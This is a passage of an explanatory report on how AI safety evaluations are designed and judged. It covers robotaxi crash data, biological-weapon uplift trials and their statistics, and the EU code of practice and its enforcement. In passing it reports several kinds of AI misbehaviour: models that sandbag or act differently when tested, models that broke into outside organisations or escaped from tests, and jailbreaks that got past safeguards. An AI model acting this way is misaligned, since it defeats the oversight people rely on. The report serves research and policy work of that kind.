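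Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving and advanced driver-assistance systems. Crashes are closer to what the public cares about than disengagements are, but the data collected under the order don't include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Lin and colleagues add that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports can describe the same crash, and that some companies can find out more about a crash than others. A company may therefore look worse than its competitors because its cars record more data.

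The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, counts 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. It treats these totals as a sign of where the cars operate, not as evidence that California is the most dangerous place for them, which is the sounder interpretation.

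The robotaxi company Waymo supplied the missing mileage for its own cars. Its researchers compared the cars' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger comparative evidence than either set of public reports, though it depends on whether the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo also had an interest in the outcome and helped choose the comparison. Outsiders often lack the mileage and sensor records that the analysis requires, so excluding operators would not solve this problem. Lin and colleagues want operators to disclose their methods and independent teams to repeat the work where they can.

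Even 7.14 million miles are too few to establish a company's rate of fatal crashes. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for American drivers.

An average can also hide a problem on one type of road. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If only a small share of a company's miles pass through such zones, the danger there will barely affect its overall crash rate.

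By then California had abandoned disengagement reports. Rules adopted in April 2026 replace them with reports of system failures, cars stuck in traffic, hard braking and total miles travelled. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV explains that commenters had warned of companies having to report many routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The new measures are better defined. Hard braking, for example, means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which doesn't depend on how nervous the test driver is. Companies with a permit for commercial service never had to file disengagement reports, so the state's best-known safety figures left out the service the public was using. Most of the new reports, including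 those of crashes and miles, also cover commercial cars, although companies must report hard braking only during testing.

### What carries over to general AI models

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" to stop readers from treating monitoring data as a fair comparison. Evaluators would begin with the claim they want to make, then state what must be true for the data to support it. The contract addresses five kinds of mismatch, each of which could also affect data on general AI models.

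| Mismatch | What the evaluator must state | How it could arise with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | Which ability the claim is about, and why the measured events represent it | A developer presents a high refusal rate as proof of safety |
| Exposure | How many opportunities there were for the event to occur | A report counts cases of misuse but not conversations |
| Domain | Which users and conditions the claim covers | A developer applies results from English chats to an agent that controls a computer |
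| Capture | How people or systems notice, classify and record events | The company with the best monitoring reports the most misuse |
| Governance | Who had access to the data, who chose the comparison, and who can check it | A developer picks the older model that its new one has to beat |

Several of these overlap with the eight guarantees, and the exposure and domain requirements are the most useful additions for incident reports. The contract is still a concept that Lin and colleagues haven't tried on a real dataset, and they leave open how well it would transfer beyond driving.

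New York's experience with coverage is relevant to the audits that some lawmakers have proposed for frontier models. If a company can decide for itself that a rule doesn't apply, the public can learn nothing from its failure to publish an audit. This problem should be easier to avoid with frontier models, because few companies build them and regulators know who they are, whereas nobody has a list of the New York employers that use hiring tools. Companies would still have an incentive to withhold bad results, and it would be strongest where publication helps people sue but no rule defines an acceptable result.

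The human baseline is harder to transfer. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because people drive enormous distances and many of their crashes leave a record. There is no similar record of how often people try to make a biological weapon with and without a chatbot's help, and regulators can't wait for enough attacks to calculate a rate. Regulators can also restrict a driving system's stated operating area, as California did with freeways, but a general model has no such area to restrict.

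For more frequent and less serious harms, such as bad medical advice or agents that delete files, incident reports could work much as they do for cars. They would have an advantage over laboratory tests, since a model is less likely to behave as though it is being tested when it is in real use. Developers would need to publish the number of conversations or tasks alongside the incidents, and explain how they looked for incidents.

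## Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AI developers have no record of real attempts to make biological weapons, so they have to use harmless substitutes to test whether a chatbot would help. The cheapest is an exam for the model, and the most realistic so far is an eight-week trial in which novices worked in a laboratory. Readers have to make an assumption to draw conclusions about a real attempt from any of these tests.

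| Kind of test | What the testers observe | What a reader has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model picks the right answers | A model that knows the answers can also give a person useful advice |
| Written tasks for the model alone | Whether it produces a sound plan or design | Graders can recognise a workable plan, and a person could carry it out |
| Uplift study on paper | Whether people write better plans with the model than with the internet alone | Better plans lead to more success in a laboratory |
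| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete practical tasks more often with the model | The tasks, equipment and volunteers resemble those of a real attempt |

Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a model that does badly on exams probably adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous because exams leave out many of the difficulties of real work. They reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Exams made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

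An exam could support a rule-out claim (that a model lacks a dangerous ability) only while models scored below experts. By early 2025, they no longer did. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026).

An exam also loses value once developers have trained against it. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind used different tests for different readers. Developers could run "development evaluations" as often as they liked, while "assurance evaluations", which informed the release decision, used prompts that the developers never saw.

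A test with human participants measures the model and its user together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. The novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), but they did worse than the models alone. A user who learned to rely on the model more skilfully could therefore do better.

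### OpenAI's study of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described what was then the largest study of whether a model gives people better information about biological threats. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. The biologists who were given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and lost some time trying to get past its refusals.

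Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher for completeness. For students, the gains were 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

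OpenAI used a stricter standard because it had made many comparisons. A team that runs 50 comparisons at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction makes false alarms less likely by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off to 0.1%. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without a correction.

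OpenAI opened the post by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Further down, it interpreted the same data as a sign that the unrestricted model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The press mostly repeated the opening. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon* also relayed Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI was trying to ease lawmakers' concerns. That was a journalist's guess, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left out the footnote. But "at most" gave readers an upper limit, which a non-significant result can't provide.

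### What 25 people in a group can show

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected within days of the study's publication. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons for an effect, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that groups of 25 are very small, and that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

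The second objection is the stronger one, and simple arithmetic shows why. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of 25 and an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest effect that reaches this power is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the square root is how much the averages of two such groups typically differ by chance. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, so an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large. The study would usually fail to detect smaller effects.

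| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 25 per group | People needed per group for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 11% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26 |

OpenAI's tests were one-sided, looking only for improvement, which lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.7. The Bonferroni correction raises it to more than 1.1 if OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations.

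If the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points (an invented figure, but one that fits OpenAI's footnote), a true gain of 0.88 points would be about half a standard deviation. An uncorrected two-sided test would miss a gain of that size around 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.1 to 1.9 points. A researcher could accurately describe that interval as "anything from no help to nearly two points out of ten", which is much less reassuring than "at most mild".

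Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on all five. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a fourfold difference like this, or a larger one in GPT-4's favour, about 17% of the time. As for the correction, choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would also risk a false alarm. Marcus suggested a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers register in advance, which would avoid this problem.

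OpenAI conceded much of this in its own post. It wrote that the sample allowed it to detect only very large effects, and that standard statistics guard against false positives, although a false negative could do far more harm in this field. It also had a good, if unusual, reason to keep the study small, since every participant learns something about biological threats, but this doesn't make the results more reassuring.

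### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 was such a model, but explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

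This was enough under Anthropic's safety framework, which requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's 2024 study had started from the opposite presumption, that the model gives no help until the data show otherwise. A small and noisy study favours release without new safeguards if testers have to prove danger, but it favours caution if the developer has to prove safety.

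The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it assessed, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models. With groups this small, a conventional statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations.

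The trial's threshold may also have been impossible to reach. According to Ho and Berg, the internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic defined "significant additional risk" as five times that baseline, or 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, even a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold improvement. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale may have gone higher, but the system card did not give its range.

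Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models. The other biological tests in Anthropic's system card gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology questions with images | Matching the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Four public biology benchmarks | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
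| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 (52%) |

Anthropic considered the virology test saturated, because even the previous model had beaten the experts, and thought the human grading of the 33 questions unreliable. These problems weaken both the warning a reader could take from the first row and the reassurance they could take from the last. Given this evidence, "we can't rule it out" was a fair summary. Ho and Berg reached a similar view. They found no strong evidence that the models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought Anthropic largely justified in acting.

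After the decision, Anthropic still had to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help for experts developing new kinds of threat. Part of the evidence came from a single specialist who questioned the model for two days. Anthropic also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, so it had to be confident that this model was well below the ASL-3 threshold.

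The new filters, added as a precaution, could occasionally block legitimate scientific questions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began building the safeguards before it had a model that needed them. OpenAI soon took a similar approach. Fortune (2025) reported that in June OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" risk level. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then gave that classification to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It later did the same for GPT-5.

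### Reports that don't explain their conclusions

A few weeks after the Opus 4 release, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that the problem was general. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies publish test results, often strong ones, and then declare a model safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

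Stein-Perlman gives examples from all three leading companies. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biological tests, but OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below its risk threshold or what result would have exceeded it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities, citing six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. With an earlier model, Anthropic had called its public biology benchmarks saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Its Claude 4 report used them again without mentioning this.

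Stein-Perlman also argues that companies' tests draw out too little of what their models can do. The clearest examples come from outside biology. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with more effort, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a score for AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by letting the model make several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked, because outsiders don't have the information for a systematic analysis.

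One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that a model can do very well on current tests and still be of limited practical use, because the tests don't require it to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes. The commenter could not see why, on that view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Another reader, replying to a copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the reports were mainly a signal to "the public and their shareholders". The reader gave no evidence for this, and a company writing only for shareholders would be unlikely to volunteer that its models were "on the cusp".

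A better defence of companies' secrecy is that details of a biological test could help an attacker. Ho and Berg partly accept this. They ask whether the tests are for the public, for policymakers or for the companies themselves, since the answer affects how much a company should disclose. But publishing the range of possible scores in an uplift trial would not help an attacker, and neither would stating which result would change the company's mind.

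Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much any of this matters, and doubted that test results affect companies' decisions much in practice. The Opus 4 safeguards are some evidence that they can. Stein-Perlman's main point seems right, because the reports did leave out the reasoning that connects results to conclusions. The conclusions could still be true despite this poor support, but finding out whether these models could help a novice required laboratory tests.

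### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that experiment at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short. In this one, 153 novices attended 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for part of the process of making a virus. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

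| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | One-sided P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell-culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell-culture task, those who kept attending | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main outcome shows no sign of an advantage from AI, but too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect one. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

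Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that participants with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined model after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a registered test would be.

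The uplift was a factor of 4.2 in the computer-based study and 1.4 in this trial, which suggests that much of the apparent uplift disappears when people move from computer-based tasks to laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video teaches manual skills better. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have got more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

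Two public accounts of the trial described its result differently. The summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, put the phrase "not statistically significant" next to its description of a positive trend. A forum post was titled *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, which claims there was no effect when the trial only failed to detect one. The post's main argument, which is more careful, is that novices are the wrong people to test because experts will reach a dangerous level of ability first. OpenAI's 2024 scores fit this argument, since experts gained more than students, but the experts also had the less restricted model.

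The trial tested several of the models whose reports Stein-Perlman had criticised. Novices did not get much further with them, so the companies may have been right that these models fell short of the threshold, but they reached that conclusion before anyone had this evidence.

### What newer system cards rely on

Developers have since moved towards testing experts. In a late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

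These are still tests on paper, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. It is therefore unclear whether the better result for experts would carry over to laboratory work, where novices lost most of their advantage. Experts may lose less of theirs, since they already have the manual skills and can tell when a model is wrong.

Reporting standards have developed unevenly. The STREAM framework sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) used it to compare recent model reports and called for more openness where reporting was still limited. But STREAM explicitly excludes randomised trials, which companies increasingly need as evidence.

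### What a trial would need to rule out danger

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers a standard for such trials, based on five principles. A trial should measure the ability it claims to measure, and any difference between the groups should come from the AI alone. The researchers should state which people and settings the result applies to, have enough data to support their conclusion, and publish enough for others to check it.

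Active Site's trial does well on several of these, particularly registration in advance and blind assessment. It does less well on keeping the treatment constant. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the model version, but participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. Four people in the internet-only group also admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change any conclusion.

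The guidelines' statistical advice needs some adapting for a developer that wants to rule out danger. The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005, ten times stricter than usual, for new claims that AI causes an effect, which protects against false discoveries. The developer needs to avoid missing a real effect, and a stricter level makes it easier to miss one and report "no significant uplift". The guidelines' emphasis on effect sizes and confidence intervals is more useful here. The developer would decide beforehand how much uplift is too much, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that amount.

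By this standard, Active Site's result is more informative than its P value alone. The published counts give a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference in completion rates. The trial was too small to detect a doubling, but under its own conditions it excludes a 15-point increase, METR's example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy. It also excludes a fivefold increase, the multiple Anthropic had used for its written plans. Whether the result rules out danger depends on which of these increases a regulator cares about, and nobody had set that limit in advance.

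A stricter limit requires a much larger trial. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI and the model makes no difference. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding, with 95% confidence, a rise of five percentage points. It would need about 7,600 in each group to exclude a rise of one point. If 1,000 people made a serious attempt, a one-point rise would mean ten more successes, so a regulator could reasonably want the larger trial but be unable to get it.

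The participants would also have to be good at using the model. A null result from people who barely use its features is weak evidence about a determined attacker with months to practise, so the trial would need longer training, better tools or some proof of skill before it began. It would also need to include both experts and novices if the developer wanted to make claims about both.

Time may be a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. A researcher on the Active Site trial wrote in METR's post that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark, but took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The researcher proposes running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests companies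 use for each release. This would work for a model that stays on the company's own servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows a serious risk, but not for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

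## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2025, European law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to check whether those models could help someone make a weapon. This requirement did not yet apply when OpenAI ran its 2024 study and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A systemic risk stems from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk.

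The standardised protocols did not exist. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that the EU was the first jurisdiction to make such evaluations compulsory and that nobody had set standards for their quality. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. The code's Safety and Security chapter explains how a developer should test a model with systemic risk.

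Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on a safety benchmark for AI agents, explains that the code is an interim way to show compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, and that nobody had yet requested one.

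### What the code means by rigour

Before placing a model on the market, a developer that follows the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. Its evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed benchmark alone is not enough.

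These evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary gives examples of how to show it, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, blind grading and keeping test questions out of the training data. Because these are only examples, a company could report 60 failed attempts without the 4.9% upper bound and argue that it had shown internal validity in some other way.

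The code defines external validity much as researchers do, but its examples are weaker than the definition. Under the code, a developer may help show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world, but a list of differences doesn't establish that the result holds despite them. The definition may also be too demanding for some risks, such as loss of control, for which Uuk and colleagues rated no study's external validity as "reasonable".

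A developer may show that a test is reproducible by securely giving the data, code and methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Office could then repeat a test that outside researchers could not.

The code does not mention construct validity. External validity partly overlaps with it, but developers don't have to define the ability they mean to measure or show that their test measures it.

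The code's rules on elicitation are its strongest part. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to keep testers from underestimating the model and to limit the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must at least match the effort and skill of the attackers they are worried about, and test the model with the kinds of tools it will have when deployed. Testers should get a version with as few safeguards as possible, and enough computing power, engineering help and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Britain's AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Active Site's laboratory trial took twice the suggested minimum, excluding preparation.

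"At least match" is a lower standard than the advantage over criminals that Barnett and Thiergart had in mind. A team that only matches the attackers it expects has no margin if the real ones are better.

### When outside evaluators are not required

The code requires both the developer's own staff and independent outsiders to evaluate a model. The outsiders must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The code does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

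Under one of two exemptions, a developer may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then explain the search to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it riskier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which is a stricter standard than the code sets.

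The reference model does not need to have had an outside evaluation either. A developer can use any model that was already on the market when the code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 and o3 could qualify.

The exemption is sensible for small updates, which would otherwise take up scarce evaluators' time. It would also have improved on OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company would have had to justify that claim to the AI Office with scores. But it makes independent testing depend on benchmarks, and a model can be more dangerous than its predecessor in ways no lightweight benchmark measures.

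### Thresholds that developers choose

A developer must divide each of the four named risks into tiers based on what a model can do, and explain which tiers are acceptable and why. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. These rules do not set any tier's level.

For example, the code would not have ruled out in advance the threshold in Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, which may have been unreachable. Anthropic would have had to describe the scoring and justify the threshold to the AI Office, which could then have noticed the problem.

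A developer could also choose a tier after seeing its test scores. It must confirm its safety framework, including the tiers, at least two weeks before launch, and by then it may have finished many of its tests. It can update the framework later, but must record what changed and why.

The drafters considered key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of whether a developer has kept a commitment. The introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) explains that the draft has none. The chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and warned readers not to expect indicators in the final version. Without indicators, the code is a weaker common standard, because the AI Office has to judge each developer's reasons instead of checking an agreed figure. But fixed indicators would have given developers a target to train towards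 and might have gone out of date within months.

The draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text has 10. The duties didn't necessarily become lighter, since one commitment can contain many measures.

The code's language on rigour is closer to what outside researchers had asked for. In November 2024 Paskov and colleagues proposed that EU evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The final code uses the first three terms, though the drafters may not have taken them from this paper, since all three are common in research methods.

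| Guarantee | Treatment in the code | What the text requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined construct | Left to the developer | A description of the tests and tasks |
| Comparison or baseline | Required where applicable | Scores beside human baselines and across model versions |
| Full elicitation | Named | State-of-the-art methods that at least match relevant attackers |
| Stated uncertainty | No rule for individual results | A safety margin that allows for uncertainty, with sample size and statistical power only as examples |
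| Threshold fixed in advance | Required, but the developer picks the level | Written tiers at least two weeks before launch |
| Reproducibility | Named | Results others could repeat, though giving the AI Office the materials may be enough |
| Independence of the tester | Named | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions |
| Complete reporting | Required for the AI Office only | All relevant results to the Office, and at most a summary to the public |

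### A full report for one reader

The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must give all relevant test results and explain how testers ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities and what access outside evaluators had. It must also justify the decision to release the model and state what would make that justification fail. Stein-Perlman found this reasoning missing from companies' public reports, but the code only requires developers to give it to the regulator.

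The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets officials see what the developer counted as a failure. But if one transcript in ten shows a problem that the developer missed, five samples have only a 41% chance of including one. The Office can ask for more samples.

The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A developer that relies on the "similarly safe or safer" rule doesn't have to publish one. California's law also relies on disclosure but has lighter testing requirements.

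After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" rule applies. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. If this works, outsiders could publish findings that a company left out of its summary. Participants in NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise could not easily do this.

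The code also eases the launch-day rush that David Robinson complained about at OpenAI. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it may accept a shorter interim report and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one. The extra time may improve the reports, but officials receive the full report after the model is already on sale. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

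### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or have others do so, and can demand the access this requires. Under Article 93 it can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

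Developers can also be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. Readers of a system card have no comparable way to make a company answer a question.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the Office. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

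In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, monitoring and "external evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

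All of these actions use the AI Office's power to request information. The Office doesn't appear to have announced its own evaluation of a model or ordered a corrective measure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September, so at least some European officials have results that do not come from the developers.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend when models escape from tests. Many of the code's duties take effect when a company places a model on the market, but a model can do damage during testing months earlier. The code calls for risk assessment throughout development, but the lighter tests it requires during that time need not meet its standards of rigour.

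Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. This would matter because a regulator that can only read the reports has little protection against a badly designed test.

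### No questions on losing control

Public benchmarks would be the easiest way for a developer to meet the code's requirements, but they provide very little evidence about loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that European regulators worry about. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automating AI research. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage and unreliable performance for 31.2%, which leaves about 7% for everything else.

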